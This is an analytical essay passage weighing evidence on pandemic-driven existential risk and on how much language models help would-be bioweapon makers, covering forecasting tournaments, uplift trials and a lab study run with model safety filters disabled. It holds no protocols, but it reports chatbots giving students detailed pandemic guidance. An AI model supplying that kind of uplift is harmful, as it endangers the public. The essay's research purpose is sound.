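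Thorstad's claim gets better support from Lewis, who disagrees with him about the risk. Lewis considers biological catastrophe one of the most important problems in the world, yet his impression is that there is "substantial scepticism" among experts about disasters large enough to threaten civilization. He summarizes their reasons fairly: past outbreaks are reassuring, bioterrorism kills almost nobody in a typical year, and people who make a career out of a risk seldom call it small. He has no obvious motive to exaggerate how many colleagues doubt him, but he gives no count to back up his impression.

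For the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in short-range forecasting contests, and 80 experts, of whom 14 specialized in biorisk. Williams reports their median forecasts from the end of the tournament. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

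| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

JWS pointed out that Part 11 of Thorstad's series mentions that superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.01% during the tournament, but omits that the biorisk experts raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. The omission matters because the biorisk experts are the group with the relevant expertise. Their final estimate is about a third of Ord's, which also covers permanent collapse, so they were not deeply sceptical of the risk.

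The expert figure is weak evidence, however. Fourteen biorisk experts answered before the tournament and only seven afterwards, so the rise from 0.7% to 1% may just reflect which experts stayed. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The organizers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the experts as representative of the field. According to the tournament's report, which Grilo quoted, about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Some of the agreement with Ord could therefore come from people who had already adopted his view.

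The evidence so far doesn't show that the superforecasters deserve more trust than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either group's views.

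The table does suggest where the two groups disagree most. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests, very roughly, that superforecasters expected about 1 in 80 engineered catastrophes to end in extinction, and biorisk experts about 1 in 3. The groups differ less than fourfold on the chance of a catastrophe, but more than 25-fold on the chance that one would lead to extinction. Thorstad's complaint about Ord's chapter concerns the same step, from a terrible pandemic to the end of humanity.

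The experts' answers are also puzzling. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other groups. The superforecasters thought extinction was a hundred times less likely than the experts did, yet they expected slightly more such attacks, about 0.19 in all. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had in mind routes the questions didn't cover. The extinction forecasts also run to 2100, and the experts may have placed most of the danger after 2050, which could explain part of the difference.

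The Forecasting Research Institute also assembled a 2025 panel of 46 experts with stronger credentials. More than three quarters held doctorates, and most had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, or about a 20% chance over 75 years if the rate stayed constant. Someone could accept that figure and still think Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe is far too high. Even 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites researchers whose estimates of extinction risk over the next hundred years range from just above 1 in 10,000 to perhaps 1 in 100, which is almost the same as the gap between the tournament's two groups.

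Thorstad may well be right that most specialists would reject the 1 in 30 estimate, but he hasn't shown it, and nobody has surveyed a representative sample of them.

### The arguments that defenders keep private

The tournament's organizers left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of its main round because they feared that written discussion would create information hazards. Forecasters answered these questions in separate surveys without giving reasons, so there is no record of why the biorisk experts thought extinction so much more likely than the superforecasters did.

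People who favour secrecy worry about publicity as well as instructions for making bioweapons. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a later part of the same interview series, fears that publicity alone could attract attackers, and notes that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Lewis advises newcomers against working out the most dangerous ways to alter a pathogen, and says that such research is certainly better not done in public. On this view, publishing a detailed argument for the 1 in 30 estimate might raise the risk it describes, so it is better to leave some people unconvinced than to publish one.

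Others in the field think secrecy has gone too far. An expert in the 80,000 Hours series said secrecy leads people to overestimate or underestimate risks and makes outsiders doubt that the concern is justified. A second was generally unimpressed by the confidential information colleagues had shared, and suspected their accounts of the threat contained severe mistakes that nobody could find or correct. A third argued that lurid stories about easy weapons are more likely to inspire an attacker than a frank account of the cost, the delays and the chance of getting caught.

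Thorstad recalls an effective altruist telling him that they understood why he could not believe them without detailed arguments, and accepted that. He concludes that outsiders have no reason to give up their scepticism. Defenders conclude that his scepticism reflects what he can read and is little guide to the actual danger. Both positions are reasonable up to a point. People with strong secret arguments would refuse to publish them, but people with weak ones might refuse too, so the refusal should not change an outsider's view much either way.

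Qualified people from outside the movement could review the private case confidentially and at least tell the public whether they found it convincing. A government employee in the 80,000 Hours series said that officials can already pass sensitive findings to people able to act on them, but that academics struggle to do so and need a safe way to share them.

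## Whether AI gives bioweapon makers substantial help

Ord's argument about cheap biotechnology now has an AI version, because a language model could give anyone a specialist's advice. *How to solve AI biosecurity* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to mount a large biological attack.

Thorstad disputes that AI would give bioweapon makers substantial help. He does not discuss language models in his post on Ord, but he asks there what wider access to a technique would enable people to do, and that question applies to AI too. The risk factors AI could most obviously raise are the number of people with the means to attempt an attack and the share of attempts that succeed. Almost all the studies of AI and biology are about these two factors. They provide much less evidence about how many successful attacks would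 end humanity.

### Uplift and the early studies

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with what they would otherwise have, usually the internet. The comparison matters because so much biology is already in textbooks, papers and videos. If half the people with a chatbot complete a task, but half would also have completed it with a search engine, the chatbot has provided no uplift. A trial therefore needs a control group with internet access and no model.

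In the best-known early exercise, in 2023, Soice and colleagues had MIT students from outside the sciences question popular chatbots about causing a pandemic. The students had detailed guidance within an hour, but the exercise had no control group. In *Propaganda or Science*, a forum writer called 1a3orn checked every biorisk citation in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The best evidence 1a3orn found was statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data. The rest of the evidence traced back to a single experiment without a control group.

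1a3orn also proposed that evidence of this kind must show both that the model supplies something people could not easily get elsewhere and that not having it was holding them back. Someone with good instructions but no laboratory skill, for example, gains little from better instructions.

Forum user a_g, who co-authored one of the criticized papers, replied in a personal capacity and accepted some of the criticism. The paper had tested an open model without its safeguards, again with no control group using Google. The co-author agreed that the paper therefore could not show that the open models of the time made non-experts significantly more dangerous, but maintained that more capable models would.

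The research institute RAND then ran the missing comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had about a dozen teams play non-state attackers and write plans, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. One of the two models tested slightly raised the plans' scores and the other slightly lowered them, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was significant.

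RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the result because the teams had only written plans. He had a similar worry about OpenAI's conclusion. RAND's participants also used public versions of the models, which refused many requests, so the trial partly measured how well the safeguards worked. With so few teams, only a large effect would have been statistically significant.

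At the end of 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They judged the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that neither language models nor specialized biological AI tools posed an immediate risk. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, but the models they considered are now two years old.

### Gains on paper

Newer models have surpassed the early results on written tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. OpenAI and Google have since reported that newer models also score far above the experts. Results on other tests are more mixed. On a test of finding faults in written laboratory protocols, an OpenAI model tested in 2026 still scored about ten points below the experts' 54%.

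In 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues directly tested how much language models help people, which a model's own score does not show. They gave novices questions from eight biology benchmarks, and those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken. They still did worse than the models alone, possibly because they did not know which answers to trust.

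Anthropic has run trials closer to RAND's, in which people plan or design something instead of answering questions. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Later that year, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists, those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without it 0.37, a statistically significant difference.

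The falling ratios don't show that newer models help less, because the tasks differed and each ratio depends on the control group's score. When people without a model score 0.37, even perfect scores from people with one would give a ratio of only 2.7.

These trials mean that the RAND and OpenAI findings no longer hold for planning with current models. 1a3orn's complaint about private data is also weaker now that Anthropic publishes the scores, though the company is still evaluating its own product. But even the best plans in the Mythos trial were not fully workable. In an earlier Anthropic trial, the highest-scoring plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail, so AI might double a plan's quality without making it workable.

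Models can also mislead people who know some biology. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who took part in the 2023 classroom exercise, asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those with a model did slightly, though not significantly, worse than those without, largely because they believed its errors.

### Results in the laboratory

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If laboratory work depends heavily on it, an AI model that scores well on written tests may still be little help in practice. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that assessments of AI have put too much weight on this barrier. They say people can put much of this skill into words, so a model can coach a beginner through the work.

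The best test of the question so far is a randomized trial by Active Site, a research group formerly called Panoplia Labs. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience attempted laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one of the two groups could also use leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with their safety filters switched off.

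In the AI group, four people (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to finish, so they overestimated the AI group by much more.

Active Site did find some signs that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and finished one about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains can compound when someone has to complete several steps in a row. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. In this trial, about 14 people would then have finished the core tasks with AI, but only four did.

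The result counts against a large effect in these conditions, but a determined person might have got more from the same models. Active Site paid participants by the hour and barred them from asking questions on forums. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although interpreting pictures is one of the most useful things a model can do for a beginner in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

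A smaller trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with ten novices and a harmless routine task, also found a slight benefit that was not statistically significant. Both trials used models that are now well over a year old. They are good evidence that models' scores on written tests in mid-2025 greatly overstated what a beginner could do in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey have no comparable trial to support their view. But the two trials don't show how a beginner would do with a model from late 2026.

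### Novices and people with some training

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, argued in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that researchers in this field are fixated on novices, when people who already have some skill are the more serious concern. Such people can ask better questions and spot bad answers, and they may lack only a few pieces of knowledge that a model could supply. They are also likely to benefit first, so if companies wait for novices to succeed before tightening safeguards, models may already have been helping more capable people for some time.

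Past attackers fit this description better than that of an untrained loner. People with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and the likely culprit in the 2001 anthrax letters was a senior biodefence researcher. Aum's failure can support either side. It shows that motivation, training and money were not enough at the time, but what the group lacked might have been the kind of advice a model can give.

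Those who would keep the focus on novices reply that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions of people, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 on average among the country's roughly 200,000 biologists with doctorates. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger. Experts could well have that large an advantage if a novice's chance is close to zero, as the Active Site trial suggests it was for anything harder than the core tasks. The comparison also leaves out people with a degree and some laboratory experience, who worry Moulange most and far outnumber the experts.

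Nobody appears to have run a controlled laboratory trial with such people. One could have each person do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order, to reduce the effect of differences in experience. For now, the claim that AI gives skilled people dangerous help rests on planning trials and on reports from legitimate research, such as OpenAI's finding in late 2025 that a model could improve a standard laboratory procedure.

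Specialized tools complicate the question further. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim as saying that "AI bio is not one thing". Language models mainly give advice, while other systems design proteins and genetic sequences. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Moulange describes researchers who used AI to design altered versions of a known toxin. Other software predicted that many of the designs would work, but the researchers did not make them because that would have been illegal. The example is therefore evidence about what AI can design, but not about whether the toxins could be made in a laboratory or would work. A toxin also doesn't spread from person to person, so the example has little bearing on pandemics.

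### From epidemics to existential catastrophe

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2025 expert panel how AI would change the 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's figure for 2028 rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The leading models are now so far ahead of individual virologists that they can very probably match a top team on that test.

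The fivefold increase is the experts' judgment about what such scores would lead to, made before Active Site published its trial results. Forecasters expected AI to help novices in that trial much more than it did, which is a reason to suspect that the 1.5% is too high as well. But the experts were considering every kind of attacker, including the skilled ones whom no laboratory trial has covered.

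GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* links test results to risk more explicitly, using historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. Its main scenario assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a moderately complex pathogen, and also helps them plan an attack. Active Site's figures provide a rough check on the first assumption. Four participants succeeded in one group and five in the other, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven percentage points. But those participants were novices, while the scenario concerns graduates using whatever models they have by then.

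Even if the experts are right, their forecast is about mass death, not extinction. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A government could find that worth preventing without taking a view on extinction. Anthropic likewise justifies its work on biological safeguards by placing AI biorisk among the threats that are improbable but would do great harm.

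Estimating the risk of existential catastrophe requires a further assumption about how many of these epidemics would cause one. The table assumes that each yearly figure stays constant for 75 years, which goes well beyond what the experts forecast. Its third column uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that 1 in 10,000 pandemics from laboratory research would be existential. That rate is high for these epidemics, because one that kills 100,000 people can be far smaller than a pandemic.

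| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected number in 75 years | Existential risk if 1 in 10,000 is existential | Share that would have to be existential to reach 1 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.23 | about 1 in 44,000 | about 15% |
| 1.5% | 1.13 | about 1 in 9,000 | about 3% |

Even the higher forecast then gives an existential risk about 300 times lower than Ord's. For the forecast to imply his estimate of 1 in 30, about one in 33 such epidemics would have to end humanity's prospects, and the trials and benchmarks provide no evidence that the share is that high. A fourfold increase in novices' scores on biology questions might lead to more epidemics, but it would not make them more severe.

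AI could also raise that share by helping skilled people design something worse than any known pathogen. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that engineered agents can be worse than natural ones. If he is right, existential risk could grow faster than the number of attacks, and counts of ordinary epidemics would not reflect the increase. This part of the argument has the least public evidence. Thorstad's objection to Ord, that somebody has to show such a pathogen is possible, also applies here.

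Thorstad, who doubts that AI poses an existential risk, told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying over that risk had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation. He said this left more immediate problems, such as fraud and deepfake pornography, without the rules they need. Pierson was not convinced, because she saw plenty of jobs and grants for work on AI's other harms. Thorstad's complaint is also harder to apply to biological safeguards. He says that pandemic prevention is worthwhile whether or not longtermism is true, and a safeguard that stops a model from helping with an attack is useful even if the attack could never threaten humanity's survival.
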